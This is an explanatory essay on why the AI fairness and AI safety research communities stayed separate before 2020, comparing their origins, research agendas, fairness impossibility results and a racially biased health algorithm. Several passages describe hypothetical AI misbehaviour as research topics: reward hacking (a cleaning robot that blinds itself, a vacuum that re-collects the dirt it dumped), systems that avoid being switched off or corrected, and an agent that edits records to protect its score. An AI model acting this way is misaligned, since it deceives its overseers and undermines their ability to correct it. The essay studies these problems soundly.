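# Why the AI Fairness and AI Safety Communities Stayed Separate Before 2020: The Explanations and the Evidence

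## Two research communities and seven explanations for their separation

Between 2014 and 2019, two groups of researchers worried about harm from artificial intelligence but had little to do with each other. One group studied discrimination and accountability in automated decisions that companies and governments were already making about people, such as who gets a loan or a job interview. The other studied how humans could keep control of AI systems far more capable than any that existed at the time. After 2020, members of the two groups argued in public, often bitterly, and many current explanations for their earlier separation date from those arguments. Documents from before 2020 provide much of the evidence needed to judge whether these explanations fit that period.

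"Fairness community" here means the researchers who gathered around the FAT/ML workshops (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning) from 2014 and the FAT* conference from 2018. After 2020 people more often called their field "AI ethics". "AI safety community" is used more narrowly than the ordinary sense of "safety" would suggest, for the researchers and funders who wanted powerful future AI systems to stay under control and do what people intend. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) discusses a simple definition under which any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems counts as AI safety. Most fairness research would then qualify, and some later writers deny that there was ever a split. But the paper also argues that the simple definition doesn't match well with how safety researchers and organisations talk about their own field.

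### Where the fairness community came from

The oldest root of fairness research is American civil rights law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 barred discrimination by larger employers and by institutions that took federal money, and people soon began to suspect that their selection tests were unfair. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) describes how researchers in education and hiring tried to define an unfair test mathematically between 1966 and 1976. T. Anne Cleary called a test biased if its scores consistently predicted too much or too little for members of one group. In 1973 Nancy Cole proposed that selection is fair when, in every group, the same share of the people who would succeed are selected. Machine-learning researchers published an equivalent criterion in 2016. But the earlier work had largely stopped after 1976, and Hutchinson and Mitchell found that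 later researchers had overlooked much of it. The test researchers therefore seem to have anticipated later fairness research more than they influenced it, though the law did carry over.

The Italian paper *Discrimination-aware data mining* (Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini, 2008) opens with a definition of discrimination from civil rights law. It examines when a rule that software extracts from a database, such as one for approving credit, would be discriminatory. It shows that deleting the sensitive columns does not prevent discrimination, because someone with the right background knowledge can reach the same result through a rule that looks innocent, much as lenders once refused loans by neighbourhood instead of race. In October 2011, *Big data mining, fairness and privacy* (Pedreschi, Calders and colleagues, 2011) set out a research roadmap signed by, among others, law scholars from Bologna,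 Leiden, Rotterdam and Tilburg.

Privacy research supplied another root. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, started from the principle that a classifier should treat similar people similarly. Let d(x, y) measure how much two people differ for the task at hand, and let M(x) be the probabilities with which the classifier gives person x each possible outcome. The classifier is fair if, for every pair of people,

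D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y),

where D is a distance between two sets of probabilities. Two applicants who hardly differ in creditworthiness must then have almost the same chance of each offer. Dwork and colleagues pointed out that this generalises differential privacy, a standard that limits how much the answer to a database query can change when one record changes. Put databases where the people were, and the inequality is the same.

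Scholars of technology and society had taken another approach to the subject. Abeba Birhane's entry on algorithmic bias in the OECS, an open encyclopedia of cognitive science, starts with Joseph Weizenbaum, who helped computerise banking in the 1950s and argued that this let large institutions entrench existing hierarchies. It then covers the philosopher Langdon Winner, who in the 1970s and 1980s attacked the idea that technology is neutral, and Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, who in 1996 sorted bias in computer systems by whether it came from society, technical constraints or the context of use. Evidence from the time supports part of this history, though histories written decades later can be too tidy.

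That support concerns *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, an article that Solon Barocas, a scholar of information, and Andrew Selbst, a lawyer, first posted in August 2014. The article examines what American employment law could do about discrimination that no programmer intended. The best hope was the doctrine of disparate impact, which covers practices that harm one group more than others, even without intent. But an employer can defend such a practice as a business necessity if it predicts job performance, and data mining is designed to find predictive correlations. Barocas and Selbst concluded that the law would appear to permit much of such data mining. James Grimmelmann reviewed the article in November 2014 for Jotwell, a journal where law professors recommend new scholarship. He wrote that it brought together two traditions: a philosophical one around Nissenbaum at New York University and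 a technical one around the computer scientist Ed Felten at Princeton.

A month later, many of these lines of work were represented at the first FAT/ML workshop. Barocas and Moritz Hardt, who co-wrote *Fairness Through Awareness*, ran it in Montreal on 12 December 2014 as part of the machine-learning conference then called NIPS. NeurIPS's announcement, *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, presented the workshop as a response to a White House report on big data from earlier that year, which had called for more technical expertise to stop discrimination. Four days after the workshop, Cathy O'Neil, a data scientist who sat on the closing panel, published *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014), which described people from law, computer science and policy trading ideas. Felten and Josh Kroll spoke about proving that an algorithm had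 applied the same rules to everyone. Michael Tschantz reported an experiment in which Google showed ads for high-paid jobs far more often to simulated men than to simulated women. David Robinson and Harlan Yu talked about their work with civil rights groups in Washington.

*The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) describes how fairness research grew within two years from a niche with a few papers a year into a major subfield with its own conference, FAT*. The first FAT* opened at New York University's law school on 23 February 2018. The organisers expected over 450 people for 17 peer-reviewed papers, according to the conference, which has been called ACM FAccT since 2020. *Critical reflections on FAT* 2018* explains that the asterisk is a wildcard because the organisers wanted to cover more than machine learning, and that many of the committee chairs were law professors.

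### Where the AI safety community came from

The AI safety community shares none of that ancestry. *Timeline of AI safety*, a wiki chronology, begins its scientific history with mathematicians and writers who speculated about machines that could improve themselves, among them I. J. Good in 1965 and Vernor Vinge in 1993. In July 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the first organisation, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Its stated purpose was at first to build a "Friendly, self-improving" AI. The institute later shifted its emphasis to the danger of an unfriendly one, and in 2013 it renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

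In these years the people who took the subject seriously were often transhumanists, who hope to use technology to overcome human biological limits. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the "paperclip maximizer", an imaginary machine that destroys everything else in pursuit of a trivial goal, in a 2003 paper called "Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence", so the word "ethics" did not yet belong to only one camp. Bostrom also led Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, founded in 2005. In late 2006 the economist Robin Hanson started the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky's posts there led to LessWrong, the online forum of the "rationalists", who try to reason better and who talked a great deal about AI.

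Effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, arrived later. Some of its members concluded that this meant reducing existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. According to the wiki, the movement's ties to AI safety grew stronger in 2013. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues call effective altruism and the study of existential risk foundational to the field, and describe a community that sustains itself through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. They wrote after the large donations and heavy press attention of 2022 and 2023, so their account is good evidence of what the community became but weaker evidence of what it was in 2014. The wiki's dates are easy to check, but its labels for whole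 periods, such as "close connections with transhumanism", are a compiler's judgement and so are also weaker evidence.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought AI safety to a wide readership in 2014. Two years later, a group of machine-learning researchers published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which turned the subject into problems their colleagues could work on. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, summarise the paper's five problems: negative side effects, reward hacking (a system scoring well without doing what its designers wanted), oversight that keeps working as systems grow, safe exploration, and robustness when conditions change. The Center for Human-Compatible AI opened the same year, as did the AI programme of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. Open Philanthropy justified its interest by the prospect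 of "transformative AI", meaning AI whose effects would match or exceed those of the agricultural or industrial revolution.

None of the founders or authors in this lineage appear among the Montreal speakers O'Neil listed. This suggests that the two communities were separate, but O'Neil missed the first two talks, and a dozen people invited to speak on discrimination are a poor sample of any wider group.

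### The two communities from 2014 to 2019

The table shows the main public events side by side. Several of the fairness entries involve Kate Crawford, a scholar of the social effects of data and AI. Crawford's own list of publications shows this scholarship year by year.

| Year | Fairness community | AI safety community |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | White House report on big data; Barocas and Selbst post their article; first FAT/ML workshop | Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*; the Future of Life Institute starts |
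| 2015 | The press reports that Google's photo app labelled Black people as gorillas | Puerto Rico conference and open letter on AI; founding of OpenAI |
| 2016 | ProPublica investigates software that predicts reoffending; Crawford and colleagues write the first AI Now report | *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*; the Center for Human-Compatible AI opens; Open Philanthropy makes AI safety a focus |
| 2017 | Barocas, Crawford and colleagues present "The Problem With Bias" | Asilomar conference and its AI principles |
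| 2018 | First FAT* conference, New York; Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru show that commercial face analysis works unequally across gender and skin tone | The Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion, opens |
| 2019 | FAT* meets in Atlanta and joins the ACM, the main society of computer scientists | The Center for Security and Emerging Technology opens; OpenAI at first withholds the full GPT-2 model |

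Both columns fill up at about the same time. The safety community's first organisation came fourteen years before the fairness community's, but both communities reached mainstream computer science only around 2016. So for most of the period, both fields were young and busy recruiting.

### What separation means

Anyone can check whether two communities are separate by looking at whether they share members, write papers together or cite each other, have the same funders, and attend the same meetings. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) distinguishes bridges between communities from bridges between worldviews and between research problems. Separation here refers only to communities, so two groups could work on the same problem for years and still be separate.

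The two communities could also be separate without being hostile. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe several ways of handling the divide, including open confrontation, refusal to engage, and coexistence in which each side pursues its own agenda. Under coexistence, there would be hardly any shared papers even though the two sides had not quarreled.

Homophily, a standard measure of separation in research papers, is the share of links in a network that join members of the same group. If 80 of 100 co-authorships join two safety researchers or two fairness researchers, homophily is 80 per cent. Two groups of equal size that paired off at random would already reach about 50 per cent, so researchers compare the figure with a null model, a randomised version of the same network. Roytburg and Miller did this by shuffling the labels "safety" and "ethics" among authors, and separately by rewiring the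 links while keeping each author's number of links the same. The papers they studied run from 2020 to 2025, so the results can show that a gap existed in those years but not how it began.

### The seven explanations

Each of the explanations below implies something about what the documents should contain. Several could be true together.

1. The communities had separate origins. They grew out of different disciplines and never had members in common. In that case there was no early shared membership to lose. Speaker and author lists from 2014 and 2015 should already be distinct, and nobody should be describing a departure.

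2. They had different time horizons and threat models. A time horizon is how far ahead the harms lie that a researcher works to prevent. A threat model is an account of what goes wrong, by what mechanism, and who gets hurt. People who differ on both may simply have little to discuss. The early papers should then define different problems, and researchers whose problems happened to overlap should have had more contact than the rest.

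3. Different funders paid for them. Grant records should show few donors on both sides. If money made the groups start apart, it should also have arrived before they formed.

4. They lived in different cities and moved in different networks. Contact across the line should then be more common among people who shared an employer or a town.

5. They published differently. Fairness researchers wrote conference papers and law review articles, while safety researchers often wrote for web forums and their own institutes. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* gives a retrospective version of this, in which researchers worried about existential risk built an intellectual ecosystem of their own outside academia. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh ran into the same habit when they collected papers: fairness and ethics had had two conferences since 2018, and no peer-reviewed conference was exclusively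 about AI safety. If venues were the obstacle, cross-citation should pick up once safety researchers began writing for ordinary machine-learning readers in 2016.

6. Politics and class divided them. The groups drew on people with different backgrounds and different views of who holds power. Membership and stated commitments should differ, which is fairly easy to show. The harder requirement is that people at the time gave this as a reason for keeping away.

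7. They disliked each other. If personal antagonism caused the distance, there should be quarrels that predate it, and between people who would otherwise have had some reason to work together.

Separate origins and different threat models are hard to distinguish as explanations, since someone who comes to AI from employment law will naturally see discrimination as the problem. People who moved between the two communities help separate the explanations, because they changed their topic but kept their training.

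### Two tests, and the difference between origin and persistence

A quarrel in 2021 cannot explain why two groups shared no authors in 2016, because a cause has to come before its effect. It may still explain the tone of later memories.

The same test requires a distinction between origin (what made the communities start apart) and persistence (what kept them apart afterwards), because an explanation can fail to account for the first and still account for the second. The founding of FAT* in 2018, for example, cannot have produced a distance that already existed in 2014. But it may well have prolonged that distance, because once fairness researchers had their own conference, they had one less reason to attend others.

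The other test is that a source from before the end of 2019, or from early 2020 about the years just past, outweighs a retrospective account written after the open disputes began. People misremember even when they have no stake in the matter. O'Neil wrote in December 2014 that, as far as she knew, nobody else was thinking about these questions when she took them up in 2011. Yet Pedreschi and a large group of co-authors published their roadmap in October 2011, and the version of *Fairness Through Awareness* by Dwork and colleagues now online is dated 30 November 2011. O'Neil was honest and well placed to know, she hedged, and she was looking back only three years. Recollections from 2023 of what people felt in 2015 leave more room for error, because the gap is longer and a public fight took place in between.

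Documents from the time have a weakness too, because they record some causes more fully than others. Grants, co-authorships and conference programmes are routinely published, so if they are missing from the record, they probably did not exist. Private dislike mostly goes unpublished. A lack of published quarrels before 2020 is therefore evidence against personal antagonism, but weaker evidence than a lack of shared grants would be against the two communities having the same funders.

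## What each community's research papers set out to prevent

Both communities published agendas and technical papers that name the harms they wanted to prevent. Comparing those harms is the most direct test of the threat-model explanation.

### The safety agendas

In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from powerful technology, gathered AI researchers in Puerto Rico. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, turned the discussion into a research agenda, and over 8,000 people signed the open letter supporting it. About half of the agenda concerns the short term. It asks which jobs automation will take first, who is liable when a driverless car crashes, whether autonomous weapons can obey humanitarian law, and how machine analysis of phone and camera data affects privacy. It then names four kinds of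 technical work:

- verification, which means proving that a system has certain formal properties
- validity, which means checking that a system with those properties doesn't still do something unwanted
- security against manipulation by outsiders
- control, which means keeping people able to step in once the system is running

The long-term half applies the same four headings to systems that outperform people at most cognitive tasks.

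Russell and colleagues' list does not include discrimination in automated decisions. Race, class and gender come up once, under jobs, where the worry is that automation will widen income gaps along those lines. Yet the 2014 White House report that prompted the first FAT/ML workshop had raised the concern that decisions based on big data could discriminate unintentionally, as NeurIPS noted in its workshop announcement. Russell and colleagues present their items as examples, so a single omission proves little. But time horizon can't explain it, because the list includes other near-term concerns, such as driverless cars and wage inequality.

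A more likely reason is that nobody involved in the drafting worked on it. The acknowledgements thank the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the law scholar Ryan Calo, and the agenda cites their work in its items on automation and robot law. The acknowledgements do not mention Barocas or Hardt, who had organised the FAT/ML workshop. This supports the explanation that the communities had separate origins more than the explanation that they had different time horizons.

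A year later, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, narrowed the subject to accidents. In an accident, a designer has some objective in mind, perhaps only informally, and the system built to achieve it does something harmful and unexpected. The designer may have written down the wrong objective, or may know the right one but find it too expensive to check often. Or the objective may be right and the learning process may go wrong. They illustrate the five resulting problems with a robot that cleans offices:

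- **Negative side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest route, and nobody told it that vases matter.
- **Reward hacking.** A robot that earns its reward for seeing no mess turns off its own vision.
- **Scalable oversight.** The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but nobody has time to check every item.
- **Safe exploration.** The robot should try out new ways of mopping, but not on an electrical socket.
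- **Robustness to distributional shift.** Habits that work in an office may be dangerous in a factory.

In their introduction, Amodei and colleagues write that they "strongly support work on privacy, security, fairness, economics, and policy", then say that they will discuss another class of problem. Near the end, under the heading "Related Problems in Safety", they give each of six topics just one question and a few citations. The fairness question is how to make sure that machine-learning systems don't discriminate, and its six references include *Discrimination-aware data mining* by Pedreschi and colleagues, *Fairness Through Awareness* by Dwork and colleagues, and a paper by Ifeoma Ajunwa and others on hiring algorithms. The two privacy references are about differential privacy. The four policy references include Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee on technology and work, Carl Frey and Michael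 Osborne on which jobs computers might take over, and Calo on robots. Amodei and colleagues call these topics urgent and expect "fruitful intersection" with their own.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), the safety community's best-known technical paper, cited some of the main technical papers on fairness but not *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, which had been online for almost two years. It also described the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute as a neighbouring "futurist community" whose work was more philosophical than its own, which distanced it somewhat from the theorists of superintelligence too.

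"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" shows the difference in threat models most clearly when it remarks in passing that systems that only give recommendations to people, such as speech systems, "typically have relatively limited potential to cause harm", unlike systems that control something directly. But credit scores and predictions that a defendant will reoffend are also recommendations to people, and the fairness community had formed around systems like these. This disagreement about which existing systems were dangerous did not depend on anyone's view of the far future.

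The two communities could also start from different baselines. As one remedy for side effects, Amodei and colleagues suggest penalising a robot for changing its surroundings, measured against what would have happened if it had stayed passive. In discussing a related remedy, they reason that the environment is already fairly good by human standards, so a random change will probably make it worse. That reasoning suits a robot that might break a vase, but Barocas and Selbst warned that data used in lending or hiring can carry over the prejudices of earlier decision makers. In those settings, a penalty on change would protect the pattern that a fairness researcher wants to remove. Amodei and colleagues never proposed using the penalty that way, but their assumption that existing conditions are fairly good depended on the setting they had in mind.

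### The fairness agendas

In 2014 the FAT/ML organisers also asked technical questions about how a classifier could stay accurate without discriminating, and whether anyone could test an existing classifier for compliance with a policy. The call for papers for FAT/ML's *3rd Workshop on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning* came out in 2016, the same year as *Concrete Problems*. In it, the organisers feared that complicated models would let institutions justify their decisions with "the algorithm made me do it". They also asked two questions that *Concrete Problems* does not raise: who decides what counts as fair when a machine optimises for fairness, and whether it was dangerous to treat fairness as a computational problem at all.

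Several FAT/ML organisers also signed an undated set of principles, *Principles for Accountable Algorithms and a Social Impact Statement for Algorithms*. In it, Diakopoulos, Friedler and colleagues list responsibility, explainability, accuracy, auditability and fairness. They ask developers to name a person responsible for putting harm right, give affected people a way to seek redress, and compare error rates across groups. Developers should also write a social impact statement that covers, among other things, who will have the power to change the system. They should publish it when the system launches and revisit it at least three times: during design, before launch and after launch. These are mostly duties of people and institutions, meant to prevent an organisation from making decisions about someone who cannot find out why or do anything about it.

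Even so, the two communities described some failures in similar terms. Barocas and Selbst wrote that discrimination by data mining is almost always "an unintentional emergent property of the algorithm's use" rather than a choice by its programmers. In *Concrete Problems*, Amodei and colleagues defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that may "emerge" from machine learning. Barocas's lecture slides from a month later, July 2016, *Fairness in Machine Learning (or Fairness by Design)*, covered the same difficulty. Anyone building a predictive model has to turn a practical problem into a question about a "target variable", the quantity the model will predict, and the right choice is often not obvious.

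Amodei and colleagues looked for training methods that would make a bad objective less harmful. Barocas (2019), in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, instead presented writing down an objective as a chance to debate what the problem really is, because doing so can expose the values and goals behind it. Barocas and Selbst found a tension between two theories of discrimination law, so the law did not settle that debate. Under anticlassification, the law should stop decision makers from sorting people by race or sex. Under antisubordination, it should improve the position of groups that have been kept down, which may require taking race or sex into account.

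### Fairness criteria that cannot all hold

In the autumn of 2016, fairness researchers proved that part of this choice is unavoidable. The immediate occasion was COMPAS, the reoffending software that ProPublica had investigated that year. ProPublica objected that the software wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk much more often than white ones. Its owner, Northpointe, defended it by a different standard. As *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019) explains, Northpointe showed that COMPAS scores were calibrated, meaning that people with the same score reoffended at the same rate whatever their group. In symbols, if R is the score, Y = 1 means that a person reoffends, and A is the group, then for every score r

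P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = b).

ProPublica's complaint concerned the reverse condition, that people who do not reoffend should have the same chance of a high-risk label in both groups, and people who do reoffend should have the same chance of being missed. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, 2016) extended these conditions from yes-or-no labels to scores. It observed that calibration and the two balance conditions all seem to express the same goal, that estimates should work equally well for everyone, but no score can satisfy all three except in special cases. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017; first posted in October 2016) showed a similar conflict for tools that predict reoffending, whose criteria cannot all hold when one group reoffends more often than the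 other.

An example with two groups of 100 people shows why. In both groups, 80 per cent of the tool's high-risk labels are correct, and the tool misses 20 per cent of the people who reoffend. The groups differ only in how many people reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Of these, labelled high-risk | 40 | 16 |
| All people labelled high-risk | 50 | 20 |
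| Wrongly labelled high-risk | 10 | 4 |
| People who do not reoffend | 50 | 80 |
| Share of these wrongly labelled | 20% | 5% |

An innocent person in group A is four times as likely to get the label. The general relation is

false-alarm rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m),

where p is the share of the group that reoffends, v is the share of high-risk labels that are correct, and m is the share of reoffenders the tool misses. If v and m are the same for both groups and p is not, the false-alarm rates must differ, unless the labels are never wrong or the tool catches nobody. Someone could raise group B's false-alarm rate to 20 per cent by wrongly labelling 16 of its 80 innocent people. But then only half of group B's labels would be correct, and "high-risk" would mean something different for each group.

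The two threat models differ in this respect. An accident, as Amodei and colleagues define it, requires an intended objective that the system fails to serve. In the COMPAS dispute, each side could state its objective exactly, but the objectives were incompatible. Better engineering could reduce the total number of errors, but somebody still had to decide who would bear the rest. Safety researchers recognised such choices. Russell and colleagues wrote in 2015 that people must decide what good behaviour means in each area of use, and they called this an ethical question, though they spent little of their agenda on it.

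### One health algorithm, two readings

A case from October 2019 fits both frames unusually well. American health systems use commercial software to pick out patients with complex needs for extra help. By industry estimates, such tools cover roughly 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined a widely used one and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. The software used the predicted cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for illness, but less money was spent on Black patients because they had worse access to care. Correcting the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those given extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The study covered a single algorithm at one academic medical centre, a limit that *AI health literacy as a foundation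 for responsible AI in healthcare* points out.

A safety researcher would recognise a misspecified objective in a care programme that selects patients by predicted cost. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one will receive $10,000 of care next year and the other, who has trouble getting appointments, will receive $7,000. If the programme admits everyone with a predicted cost above $8,000, it will admit the first patient and turn away the second, even with perfect predictions. More data won't help, because the predictions are already right. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al.) describes this kind of fault, an objective that does harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data".

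Russell and colleagues give a more everyday example, a robot vacuum cleaner told to pick up as much dirt as possible. It empties its container onto the floor and cleans up the same dirt again. The amount of dirt collected was a poor measure of how clean the floor was, just as cost was a poor measure of illness. Both systems had the wrong objective, but only the vacuum cleaner exploited it, which is called reward hacking. In the health software, cost was already a worse measure of illness for Black patients before anyone trained a model on it.

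Obermeyer and colleagues traced the bias to the choice of a convenient proxy and developed a corrected algorithm. This remedy also fits both fields, because a safety researcher could have proposed it without knowing any discrimination law.

The safety frame leaves out who chose cost as the measure, and for whose benefit. The case counts as an accident only if the designer meant to find the sickest patients. If an insurer had instead wanted to find the most expensive patients, the software would have worked as intended, but Black patients would have been served just as badly. Disparate impact law can cover this kind of harm without proof of intent, at least in employment.

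Raji and Dobbe (2024) made a similar objection in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, where they compared three of the five problems with real failures. They argue that an objective sometimes benefits a system's owner and harms somebody else, with the owner's knowledge. They also discuss the Uber test car that killed a woman in Arizona in March 2018. The operator was looking at a phone, which resembles a technical problem of missing supervision, but investigators blamed an "inadequate safety culture" and found that managers rarely reviewed operators' behaviour, although they had a way to do so. Raji and Dobbe wanted the people affected by a system to have real ways to object to it. They posted the paper in 2024, but its newest references are from 2020, so they probably wrote it close to the period it criticises.

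The patients in the health case could hardly know that a cost prediction had affected their care, so they could not object to it. Companies usually keep such software secret, and Obermeyer and colleagues could explain the bias only because they had unusual access to the algorithm's data and workings, as they note in the article text that Stoyanovich and Wood reprint for students in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*. *AI Safety* (2024), a critique of the term, warns that structural harm can pass as "safe AI" as long as nobody can see it. Unlike a better objective function, rules about redress and auditing address that danger.

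The fairness frame has a gap too, because it doesn't cover systems that resist correction. Researchers could study the health software's scores and build a version with a different target, and the software had no means of interfering. Russell and colleagues worried about systems that choose actions to complete a task. Such a system has a reason to avoid being switched off or altered, because either would stop it from finishing. Russell and colleagues call a system without this tendency "corrigible". Amodei and colleagues add that an agent that has found an easy way to earn reward won't be inclined to stop.

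If the health software had been an agent running the whole programme, rewarded for low costs and able to edit patient records, an auditor comparing error rates would have been relying on records that the agent could change. The accountability principles include a "sunset plan" for developers to retire a system, which assumes that the system will shut down when instructed. The fairness criteria compare predictions with outcomes and don't cover what a system might do next to protect its score. These omissions were reasonable for the software that hospitals and courts were using in 2019, but they would matter a great deal for the systems that the safety community expected.

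### Whether "safety" included present harms

Much of the later argument about the split is about whether "AI safety" ever covered the kinds of harm that fairness researchers study. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues used "safety" in both a narrow and a broad sense. They equated accident risk with what public discussions often called "AI safety", which leaves out most fairness work, but they also listed fairness among the related problems "in safety". Harding and Kirk-Giannini cite the 2016 paper's definition of accidents as an example of the broad view, in which safety means reducing harm from AI in general. Read literally, that definition would cover unintended discrimination, but the paper gives fairness only one line near the end, which suggests a narrower view.

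In *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, a founding research director of the UK's AI safety institute writes that people worried about human extinction adopted the term "AI safety" around 2015 to make their concern respectable, by widening it to include things like preventing self-driving cars from crashing. This account is weak evidence on its own because it is retrospective and attributes a motive. It has some support from the time, when Amodei and colleagues wrote that nobody needed to invoke extreme scenarios about superintelligence to discuss accidents, and that doing so could make the discussion too speculative. But they may have written this simply because they believed it, not to make the concern respectable.

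The meaning of "safety" soon narrowed again. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) used "existential safety" in its title, and the former research director recalls that people promoted this longer term to stop "safety" from being diluted. The next year, *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) described AI safety as a field focused on long-term risks from artificial general intelligence. It named *Concrete Problems* as the field's landmark, although that paper is mostly about a cleaning robot. The term has since widened again. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) finds that influential international reports often use "safety" for the full range of risks from advanced AI. Because usage has shifted, some documents support the claim that safety always included fairness, and others support the claim that it never did.

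Harding and Kirk-Giannini think that the narrow meaning, which they call the Catastrophic Conception, is as old as the phrase. But most of their dated evidence comes from 2020 or later, so it can't show how people used the phrase in 2015. Their main aim is to change how people use it. They want researchers on both kinds of harm to publish in the same venues, and AI companies to stop keeping separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. One of their best arguments is that a language model's hate speech and its bomb-making instructions both come from the text it learned from, so people who work on one problem should follow research on the other. One objection is that catastrophic risks would then get less attention. They reply that this work would lose only its automatic priority, and would keep its place if it did the most to reduce harm.

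This argument is much stronger for current models than for those of 2016, when a risk score and a game-playing agent shared little technology. Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote a 2023 paper in which Laura Weidinger and others say that generative AI was forcing separate research communities together. Even Harding and Kirk-Giannini's broad definition would not cover all fairness research, because they accept that questions about power and legitimacy, and about justice for people whom a system has already harmed, are not mainly about reducing harm.

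### Did the subject require two communities?

The papers describe different central cases, as the threat-model explanation predicts, but their subjects overlap. Both communities worried about objectives that miss what people want, and both wanted to understand what complicated models were doing. Safe exploration also had a counterpart in fairness research. The FAT/ML call for 2016 included the question of how to manage the risks of "autonomous experimentation", in which a system learns by trying things on its users. Sarah Bird, Barocas, Crawford and others wrote a paper on the ethics of this for that year's workshop. An online service that tests different treatments on people and a robot that tests different ways of mopping involve the same trade-off between learning more and harming someone in the process.

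The subject matter, then, did not prevent joint work, and the health case shows that each field had something the other lacked. But researchers could do good work in either field without drawing on the other. They could prove that two fairness criteria conflict without a theory of agents, or develop a method that stops a robot from exploiting flaws in its reward without knowing employment law. Different threat models made it easy for the fields to stay separate, both at the start and afterwards, because ignoring the other field rarely made a paper worse.

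If subject matter had been the main barrier, that barrier should have been lowest where the two communities studied nearly the same problem, as they did with experimentation. Raji and Dobbe did cite the paper by Bird and colleagues when discussing safe exploration. They worked at AI Now, the institute that grew out of Crawford's side of the field, and they wrote their paper about four years after both papers appeared.

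## How observers explained the gap between 2016 and 2020

A few writers tried at the time to explain the gap between people worried about present AI and people worried about future AI, so the public fights of 2021 to 2023 can't have shaped most of what they wrote. Nearly all of them began by saying that one group cared about AI that already existed and the other about AI that might arrive decades later. Some then decided that this difference in time described the disagreement poorly.

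### Presentists and futurists

Baum (2016), of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, gave an early version of the argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Some AI experts wanted immediate action against superintelligent computers, even if these were centuries away, while others found the fear premature. Baum thought the two groups could work on some of the same problems. An army wants its drones to kill terrorists without killing civilians, and people may one day want a superintelligence to trade shares without attacking anybody. Both examples involve the risk that a machine does unwanted damage while pursuing its goal, which is the first of the five problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

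The journal article *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018) went online the next year. In it, Baum called the two sides "presentists" and "futurists" and asked what motivated each. Baum based the answers on reading, observing and talking to both factions, without a survey.

Baum dated the presentist faction to the "AI winter", the slump that followed early predictions of human-level machines. Most researchers then turned to narrow systems and disowned such predictions. The dispute intensified after 2014, because deep learning made the predictions more plausible just as Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and several celebrities drew attention to them. A backlash followed, and his main example was a 2016 newspaper article by Crawford.

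Some of the futurists simply wanted to build a machine with general intelligence, the field's oldest ambition. Others had an ethical motive. They reasoned that if all lives count equally, and far more people will live in the future than are alive now, then whatever changes the long run matters most. People who reason this way compare advanced AI with nuclear war or global warming, and hardly ever with biased software. Baum found it ironic that the principle of equality that makes people oppose racial bias in sentencing also leads some futurists to give that bias little attention, because they expect it to have little effect on the distant future.

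According to Baum, presentists wanted to work on real systems and distrusted anything they could not test. They also worried about their reputations. Baum cites the AI researcher Nils Nilsson, who wrote that colleagues avoided advanced AI for fear of "losing our respectability". After earlier cycles of hype and disappointment, they believed that even talking about the far future could hurt the field. Many also thought that considering AI's effects on society was someone else's job. Baum compares this to how scientists often treat the National Science Foundation's two grant criteria, taking "broader impacts" less seriously than "intellectual merit".

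Baum called the debate between presentists and futurists "sometimes bitter", which is evidence that some hostility existed by 2017. But the fairness community was only a small part of the presentist side. Besides Crawford, Baum's examples of presentists include Andrew Ng, who compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and Oren Etzioni, who suggested that AI more than 25 years away did not deserve attention. Both were AI researchers, and neither was writing about discrimination. Baum considered most AI research presentist and said some presentists had no interest in society's problems. The division was therefore between futurists and most of computer science.

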